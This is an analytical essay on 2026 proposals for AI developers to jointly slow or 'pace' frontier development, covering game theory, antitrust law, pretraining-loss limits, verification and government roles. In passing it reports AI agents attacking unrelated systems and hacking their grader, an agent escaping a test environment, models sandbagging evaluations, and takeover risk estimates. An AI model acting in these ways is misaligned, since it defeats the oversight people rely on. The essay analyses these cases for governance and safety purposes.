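The leaders' statements aren't enough to tell which game they are in. Hassabis and Amodei said they would like everyone to slow down and that slowing down alone would be bad for them, but both things are true of companies in either table. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew its rivals had already slowed. Anthropic's June statement comes closest to answering this, since it implies that the company has the preferences in the second table.

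Whether companies would slow down if others did probably also depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this, because restraint becomes stable in the model only once the risk of disaster is high enough. If so, evidence about the risk could slow companies down more than promises would, because it could change their incentives from those in the first table to those in the second.

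#### How verification helps in a prisoner's dilemma

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies can sometimes keep a slowdown going if they can watch each other. Suppose the numbers in the first table are monthly payoffs and A cheats during a joint slowdown. Compared with continuing the slowdown, A gains a point each month until B finds out and starts racing too, then loses a point each month after that. A therefore comes out ahead if it can hide its cheating for more than half of the time the slowdown has left to run.

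This makes a fixed end date risky. If cheating takes four months to discover, A would lose by cheating at the start of a 12-month slowdown, but would gain by starting with fewer than eight months left. B can work this out too, and may cheat earlier. A slowdown that ends when the companies meet some safety standard, on a date nobody can predict, gives them less reason to cheat. Whether a pause holds therefore depends partly on what ends it, which Favaro and Clark left open.

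### Rivals who would see an opportunity

Karnofsky, who gave feedback on the June essay, thinks neither game matches the real situation. In both tables, the two companies want the same thing from a deal, but he expects some developers close behind the leaders to treat a pause as an opportunity.

The argument is stronger for some rivals than for others. One kind of opportunistic company would exploit another company's pause but still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. It has the preferences in the first table, so an enforceable agreement could satisfy it.

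Another kind of company would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down. A company in fourth place might prefer this because a joint slowdown would keep it in fourth place. Such a company won't join a slowdown unless the others offer it something in return or a government compels it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta may be an example. Semafor reports that while OpenAI and Anthropic backed the employees' petition, he argued in The Wall Street Journal that a few institutions should not have superintelligence to themselves, and was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom". He seems to disagree with them about how dangerous AI is, and assurances from competitors would not resolve that disagreement.

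Karnofsky's argument counts mainly against a company pausing alone. A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals verifiably do the same gives an opportunist nothing to exploit, because it won't slow down until the opportunist does. The argument does show that rivals may never meet this condition, which is a reason to doubt that the promise will achieve much, but not a reason to withhold it.

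Companies' preferences can also change. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was no chance of a slowdown and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later, Musk publicly endorsed one. Musk has not yet had to act on that endorsement, so Giansiracusa may still be right, but predictions that a rival would never agree to something deserve some caution.

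Governments are harder to persuade than companies. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, or to let foreigners inspect their advanced hardware. It adds that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, the countries keeping the agreement could not force a large power to comply. When the group promoted an international body to attribute cyberattacks, it found it easy to work out what the body should do but hard to get rival states to commit to it.

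This is a fair objection to Anthropic's emphasis on research into verification. The objection is weaker in an assurance game, where a country that can see others holding back doesn't want to cheat. But states that regard AI as a military advantage probably have the preferences in the first table.

### What an untested promise is worth

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that nobody can enforce. Most of what the leaders have said fits this description. Cheap talk should have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can work in an assurance game because each company only needs to believe that the others will join.

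Even then, the promise may not be informative. In the second table, a company that plans to race gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to slow down, which gives it a reason to promise restraint even if it doesn't mean it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A rival that understands this will give the promise little weight unless it has another reason to believe it.

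Public promises can also make it easier to start negotiations. Before September, each leader may have privately wanted a slowdown and thought the others did not. After three of them said similar things on the same day, each knew the others' stated positions and knew that the others knew their own. A leader who wants to propose talks now has less reason to worry about looking weak or naive. Staff, journalists and officials can also ask each company why it has not started negotiating. These benefits are modest, but an agreement would be harder to reach without them.

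Promises that require some sacrifice are better evidence of a company's intentions. Giving outside evaluators employee-level access inside a company is inconvenient and could expose embarrassing facts, so a company that planned to cheat would be less willing to do it. Altman's decision to match Amodei on this access therefore gives rivals better evidence than his agreement that the industry should slow down. It also suggests that one company could take a small step that requires some sacrifice, and others could copy it before anyone attempts a full slowdown.

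A conditional promise can also do harm by letting a company present itself as cautious while it speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by the autumn of 2026. This doesn't contradict the June statement, whose condition had not been met, but it means the statement alone should earn Anthropic little credit. Outsiders could reasonably ask what the company has done to bring the condition about, and whether it has made a specific offer to any rival.

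### Suspicion of commercial motives

Anthropic published the June essay days after confidentially filing to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes the timing. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

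One suspicion is that warnings about powerful AI work as advertising, because investors will pay more for a company that might be about to build it. Another is that a slowdown would benefit the companies already in front, which could keep their lead, spend less on computing power and face less pressure to cut prices.

The first suspicion is plausible but hard to test. Telling investors that a company might halt its most profitable work would probably discourage them from buying shares if they believed it. Investors who think the condition will never be met can ignore the promise and still be impressed by the claims about the technology. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about how a slowdown would work. A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to work out those details, but a company that was still looking for the answers might also have failed to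 reply.

The second suspicion affects how to design an agreement. Limiting only the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, while a freeze on everybody would protect the leaders. If the leaders insisted on a freeze on everybody, that would be some evidence of a commercial motive.

Altman's reason for supporting a slowdown combines self-interest with the public interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he said pacing would have downsides but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies are developing AI responsibly. OpenAI needs that confidence for its business, and the public benefits if the company has to earn it. A selfish motive doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea, but a company that supports one mainly for its reputation is likely to lose interest when public attention moves elsewhere, so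 the terms need to be binding.

### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to pause

A joint pause might be illegal in the United States even if every developer wanted one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause can resemble one.

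Felstead explains that the risk depends on the design. He starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Companies could do this in three ways:

- **Separate decisions.** Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little legal concern because there is no agreement.
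- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- **A formal agreement.** The companies promise one another to pause. A court could well treat this as a per se illegal limit on output.

The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Public conditional promises fall between the first and third designs. A post on X is not a contract, but if several companies posted matching promises and then slowed down together, a plaintiff could argue that the posts were an offer and an acceptance.

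A company could not count on winning under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because an industry cannot defend itself under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. But a company that paused could still face years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, so its lawyers may have good reason to advise against a pause even if it would eventually survive in court.

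Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver and wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support", while Altman said there was no need to wait. They are mostly talking about different measures. A company can write safety cases and give evaluators access on its own, so OpenAI needs no waiver for what Altman has promised so far, though it might need one for the pact he hinted at.

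The government could reduce the legal risk in three ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could say when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. This would help, but states and private parties could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption, which Felstead would want to be narrow so that companies could not use it to hide ordinary collusion. Congress could also require developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities, so that they would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement. Felstead considers such a requirement the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

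In September, two days after the three leaders backed a slowdown, President Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Even with political support, an exemption would only help companies that already want to agree, while a legal duty to stop would also bind the opportunists Karnofsky worries about, or at least the American ones.

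## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier development together

In the second half of 2026, people at the leading developers began proposing how a joint slowdown might work. Earlier, they had said they would slow down if others did. Most call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances across several developers at once. By early December the developers had not agreed on any limit, but some proposals were detailed enough to examine.

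### Two requests in July

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would receive each new model 30 days before launch. Its tests could catch a model that would be dangerous in customers' hands. They would offer less protection against a model that is dangerous inside the company, because a developer can use a model in its own research for months before launching it, or never launch it.

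Two weeks later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the software developer Simon Willison soon counted 1,324 of them. They included Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

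The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes them as arguing that no company or country can slow development alone. The signatories did not call for a pause or promise anything on their employers' behalf.

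The letter is still useful evidence about safety plans. Any plan that depends on developers coordinating needs tools that, in July, more than a thousand of the industry's own staff thought did not exist.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was Amodei's alarm at the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

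Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants developers to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordination among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to having the evaluators. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation and further voluntary measures.

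| Aim | What Anthropic is doing alone | What Amodei asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Let outsiders check developers | Giving embedded evaluators employee-like access | Governments should require this of every frontier developer |
| Slow the use of AI to improve AI | Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | The law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
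| Give safety work time to catch up | Delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and pausing general releases of new frontier models | Developers in democracies should agree on common standards, and an agency should block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities |
| Slow development worldwide | Nothing comparable | The United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls |

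Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company much as its employees do. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. This could provide much of the information a pacing agreement needs. But Amodei describes the evaluators'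 role as checking and reporting, and he does not say they could stop a training run.

### Five principles for legislation

Amodei wants a law that applies only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary in two parts, it would have five elements:

1. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
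2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and block the training or deployment of models that reached them without matching gains in safety and security.

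The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from AI writing code for filtering data, as it has for years, to models building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. A waiting period would set a limit somewhere between these two ends, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially. Regulators would have to decide which models are significantly more capable and what counts as improving the next model.

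For the last element, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh adds that thresholds and mandatory testing together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even if there were no imminent danger.

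These thresholds closely resemble the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February. Both require a developer to stop if its models' capabilities outrun its protections, but the law would also bind the developer's rivals. This difference fits Anthropic's explanation that it faced a collective action problem. The law also partly addresses Karnofsky's concern that strict targets distort a company's judgement, because an agency would decide whether the company had met them.

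In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The November proposals partly address this objection, since under them the government could overrule Anthropic. But Amodei was still only outlining possible legislation, and until a legislature acts, each company decides how much to slow down.

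### How far the voluntary steps go

Parekh notes that Amodei calls the new measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest to improve alignment and better protect the weights. Amodei says no incident caused the delay and that it could last longer. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

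Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that the waits would add up to 84 days even if AI were six generations away from escaping human control and all progress stopped during each wait. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do.

The real delay is probably much shorter than 84 days, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for capabilities research during each wait. Suppose a new model makes that research 20% faster than the previous model did. During a 14-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would take 11.7 days with the new one, so it loses 2.3 days. Over six generations, it would lose 14 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 15 days per generation, or 90 in total.

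The wait is therefore mainly useful for examining a model before it works on its successor. Safety and security staff can use the model during the two weeks, and might notice if it sabotages experiments or hides what it is doing. But METR's investigation of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. Evaluators who already work inside the company should be faster, but two weeks would still leave them little time for a difficult investigation.

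The pause on general releases reduces misuse by customers but doesn't slow research inside the company. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that data Anthropic published in December includes unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. If Anthropic keeps improving its internal models while it holds back releases, the public will know less about how capable its systems are.

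OpenAI has also accepted some delay, and neither company waited for its rivals to promise anything first. In September, OpenAI suspended both training and testing of its strongest models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. It says this came at "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's announcement, since Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though that is only one morning's price and the measures were small. Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only about 12% of a year, and he thinks the world needs an extra year or two. These steps suggest that a leading developer can sustain weeks of restraint on its own, but they are little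 evidence of whether it could sustain a year.

### Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss

A joint limit needs a common measure of progress. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed one drawn from how developers train language models.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, to solve problems, write code and behave well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, before this further training. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss is 0.69. Perplexity expresses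 the same measure on another scale, as e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 2.5 for the first model and 2 for the second.

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could measure general intelligence no matter how much of the development work AI does. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Developers would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then set further limits in the same way.

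Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to have become less reliable by then.

There may be little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI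 used only a small amount of test text.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that developers should have to prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

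### Kaplan's data and objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

#### Loss ignores later training

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces some of Kaplan's data. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column shows what would have happened if developers had agreed never to let the loss fall below 0.89, a limit chosen here only as an example.

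| OpenAI model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed under a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

A developer with a base model like GPT-4o's could have raised its model's score from 127 to 149 while its loss changed by only 0.002, and it would have complied with the agreement throughout. A rival with a model like GPT-4.5 would have had to stop, although that model scored 12 points lower than o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

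The same thing happened at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

#### Companies can manipulate the number

A developer could make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, for instance by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Suppose its new model has a loss of 0.88, which is below the allowed minimum of 0.89. The developer could adjust the training so that the loss rises to 0.90, and later training could make up the difference. It would then meet the limit with an equally capable model. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks such tricks would cost a company almost nothing.

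Even honest developers would struggle to compare their numbers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60.

Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this problem. The developers would also need to use the same test text, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own code. An outside evaluator would probably have to keep the shared text secret, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well.

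#### A limit could make development more dangerous

If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. In this kind of training, a badly designed practice environment can reward a model for cheating. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

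Lorica mentions a further problem that Anthropic raised. Companies could spend the time before a limit rises finding better ways to train models, and capabilities might then jump as soon as it does.

#### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan wants developers to keep tracking loss and also track how capable models are when all their training is done, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

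His objections are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose doing so. In the example above, developers could have combined the loss limit of 0.89 with a maximum capability score of 140. The score limit would have stopped o1 and o3, and the loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5.

Capability scores have weaknesses too. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lorica notes that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also has an advantage over the most familiar alternative, a limit on the computing power used to train one model. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than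 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A limit at that level would not have covered them.

The larger gap is in the milestones that developers would have to reach before crossing a limit. Anthropic has begun publishing measurements of how well people oversee its AI agents, but Pachocki leaves the milestones to a future industry standard. Developers could agree on every measure of capability and still disagree about whether they had done enough to cross a limit.

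### Pacing within the United States

In the week after the July letter, forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four tentative ways the US government could pace American developers by law, starting with the simplest.

| Rule | What auditors would check | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause, with all computing power serving outside customers | That no computing power goes to training or research | Generate training data beforehand, and let staff keep finding ways to run models more efficiently |
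| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research | That the customers are real, and that the safety work is public | Have a "customer" generate training data and send it back |
| AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether a newer model is helping with AI research | Describe the research as testing or safety work |
| A maximum level of risk for each company | Forecasts of the risk from the company's operations | Press the assessors to give low estimates |

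#### Minimum shares of computing power

The government might require a company to use 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities. The company could still earn money from its existing models.

Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from the 25% reserved for safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The government could start with a minimum of 5%, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it.

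The forecasters assume that the published research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, bringing the effective total to 10%. A company that had been spending half its computing power on capabilities would then have the equivalent of a fifth of that.

The drawback is that fixed shares slow development most while AI is relatively weak. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth more later, when AI is both more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

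#### Research with older models

Requiring companies to use older models for AI research would produce the opposite pattern, with faster progress early and slower progress later. It would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so outsiders would have time to find problems.

Nine months is at least three times the wait Amodei suggests for the law. Under both rules, auditors would have the difficult task of looking at what a model was doing and deciding whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice.

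#### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best option if the government can run it well. Several outside assessors would have employee-level access to each company and estimate its risk over a specific future period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company could move faster when it had good evidence of safety. A company that caught a model trying to corrupt its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model, not just slow down.

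The forecasters' example assumes a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly if development goes at full speed, and about 40% with the risk limit in place. They translate this into an average of roughly 1% per company per month for three companies. They point out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly limit also permits more total risk the longer the transition takes. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years. A government that used this approach to gain more time would need to lower the monthly limit or set a limit for the whole period.

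The approach also depends on competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies and officials. A government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with a rule about computing power that applied equally to every company.

Any of the four options would bind American developers that would rather keep racing. Foreign developers could keep racing, but the AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to slow somewhat because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal.

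### What verification would have to detect

A developer could break a pacing agreement by training a model it had promised not to train, using a new model for research too early, or hiding how capable a model is. It could also nominally comply with every limit by labeling its capabilities research as something else.

That last possibility makes definitions important. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that meets three conditions. Progress should slow when companies spend less computing power on the activities it covers, the definition should still work when companies try to get around it, and reasonable experts should be able to apply it consistently. Counting everything a company does would meet all three, but would leave it no room for safety research or serving customers.

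Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions, but would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They don't worry much about activities that use little computing power. A small experiment can produce an important idea, but a company would usually need a lot of computing power to turn the idea into a better model, and that use would count.

Another difficulty is that a company could hide a model's capabilities by training it to do badly on tests of AI research so that it stays under a threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could train the model further on similar tasks to see whether its performance jumps, and have other AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

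The tools for checking a cooperative company are early but usable. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, and permanent evaluators could watch for violations as they happen. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already impose some form of pacing with little setup time, though preparation would make it more effective and less costly.

Checking foreign developers is much harder. An evaluator in a company's offices can inspect the computers the company declares, but may never learn about a secret data centre elsewhere. Amodei says international coordination depends on taking this problem seriously, and the July signatories asked governments to help develop the missing verification tools. Until those tools exist, evaluators could support an agreement among American companies more easily than one that includes China.

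### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

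Shared alerts could help developers learn from one another's accidents, and Amodei wants every frontier company to treat the Hugging Face incident as its own. But a company could double its pace of development without breaking any of these promises, and the words "where appropriate" leave it a lot of freedom over testing.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two governments, the signatories have no way to bind most of the world's frontier developers. The absence of Google and Meta also matters because promises like the one Anthropic made in June take effect only if the other developers at or near the frontier slow down too.

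## Plans that assume governments will take charge or become partners

Several developers' safety plans depend on the US government. A plan may assume that the government will regulate every developer, help protect models from theft, accept the developer's limits when it buys AI, or take over the most dangerous work itself. A government can do any one of these without the others.

| What the state would do | Plans that count on it | What goes wrong otherwise |
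|---|---|---|
| Regulate every developer | Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry; METR's original advice on escape clauses | Careless companies avoid costs that careful ones bear |
| Help with security | Any plan to keep model weights from a determined foreign state, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy | A thief can run the model without its safeguards |
| Contract on the developer's terms | Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models | The customer demands that the limits go |
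| Take over the work | Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a national project | Companies reach the most dangerous stage on their own |

Anthropic says openly that it needs regulation, but it mostly leaves its need for security help unstated. In version 2.2, it promised protection against theft by states without saying that a government might have to supply some of that protection. Google aims to warn governments about a model with an unmitigated risk, which also assumes that the official who gets the warning has the power and expertise to act on it. None of the developers' plans described so far relies on a government takeover.

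### Aschenbrenner's national project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that the state will take over. He meant it mainly as a forecast. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the US government to become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about 2030.

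He did not think the government would have to nationalise any company. Its relationship with the leading labs and cloud companies might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and they might join a national effort more or less voluntarily. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner gave four main reasons:

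- **Authority.** A technology with such military importance needs a chain of command and constitutional checks, not a chief executive and a company board.
- **Security.** A start-up cannot keep its secrets from a foreign intelligence service that wants them badly.
- **Safety.** Companies running neck and neck cannot stop to solve alignment problems, but a single project with a secure lead could spend some months of it on safety.
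- **Diplomacy.** Only a government can negotiate limits with other governments or offer them a share of the benefits.

The security argument is the strongest of these because it depends least on the character of whoever is in power. The safety argument holds only if the project's leaders use their lead to be cautious rather than to get further ahead. The authority argument holds only if courts and legislators supervise a secret programme.

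Aschenbrenner's forecast for the technology looks fairly good so far, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. His forecast for Washington could still come true by 2028, but by the end of 2026 the government was not preparing to merge the labs, and the president had told them to police themselves. He was right that the government would not simply leave powerful AI to start-ups. It has claimed control over particular models and uses, but it has not taken responsibility for how companies develop them.

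### Security that needs a state

The RAND scale that Anthropic and Google use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each of its five security levels (SLs) is defined by the attackers it should stop. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and SL4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states. SL5 should stop those states' top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars.

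Nevo and colleagues concluded that SL5 is not currently possible and that reaching it will likely require help from national security agencies. These agencies know things about foreign spies' methods that companies don't, and they can investigate staff and equipment suppliers more thoroughly than a company can.

Anthropic and Google recommend security near SL4 for some of their most dangerous capability levels. Even if every developer met that standard, a foreign state that made stealing a model a top priority would probably succeed. States are more likely to try to steal more capable models, so the gap between SL4 and SL5 matters most for models that could automate AI research. A plan for those models should specify which agency the developer expects to help and what the developer will do without that help.

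*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions reports that by June Anthropic was helping the government, with half a dozen engineers embedded with the National Security Agency (NSA) for offensive cyber operations. An agency that uses a company's models in this way has a good reason to protect them, but also a reason to want them to become more capable soon.

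### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic seemed to have the kind of partnership Aschenbrenner described. Its model Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Anthropic also signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

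Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the same day Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

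That label is normally for foreign adversaries. Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in lost business.

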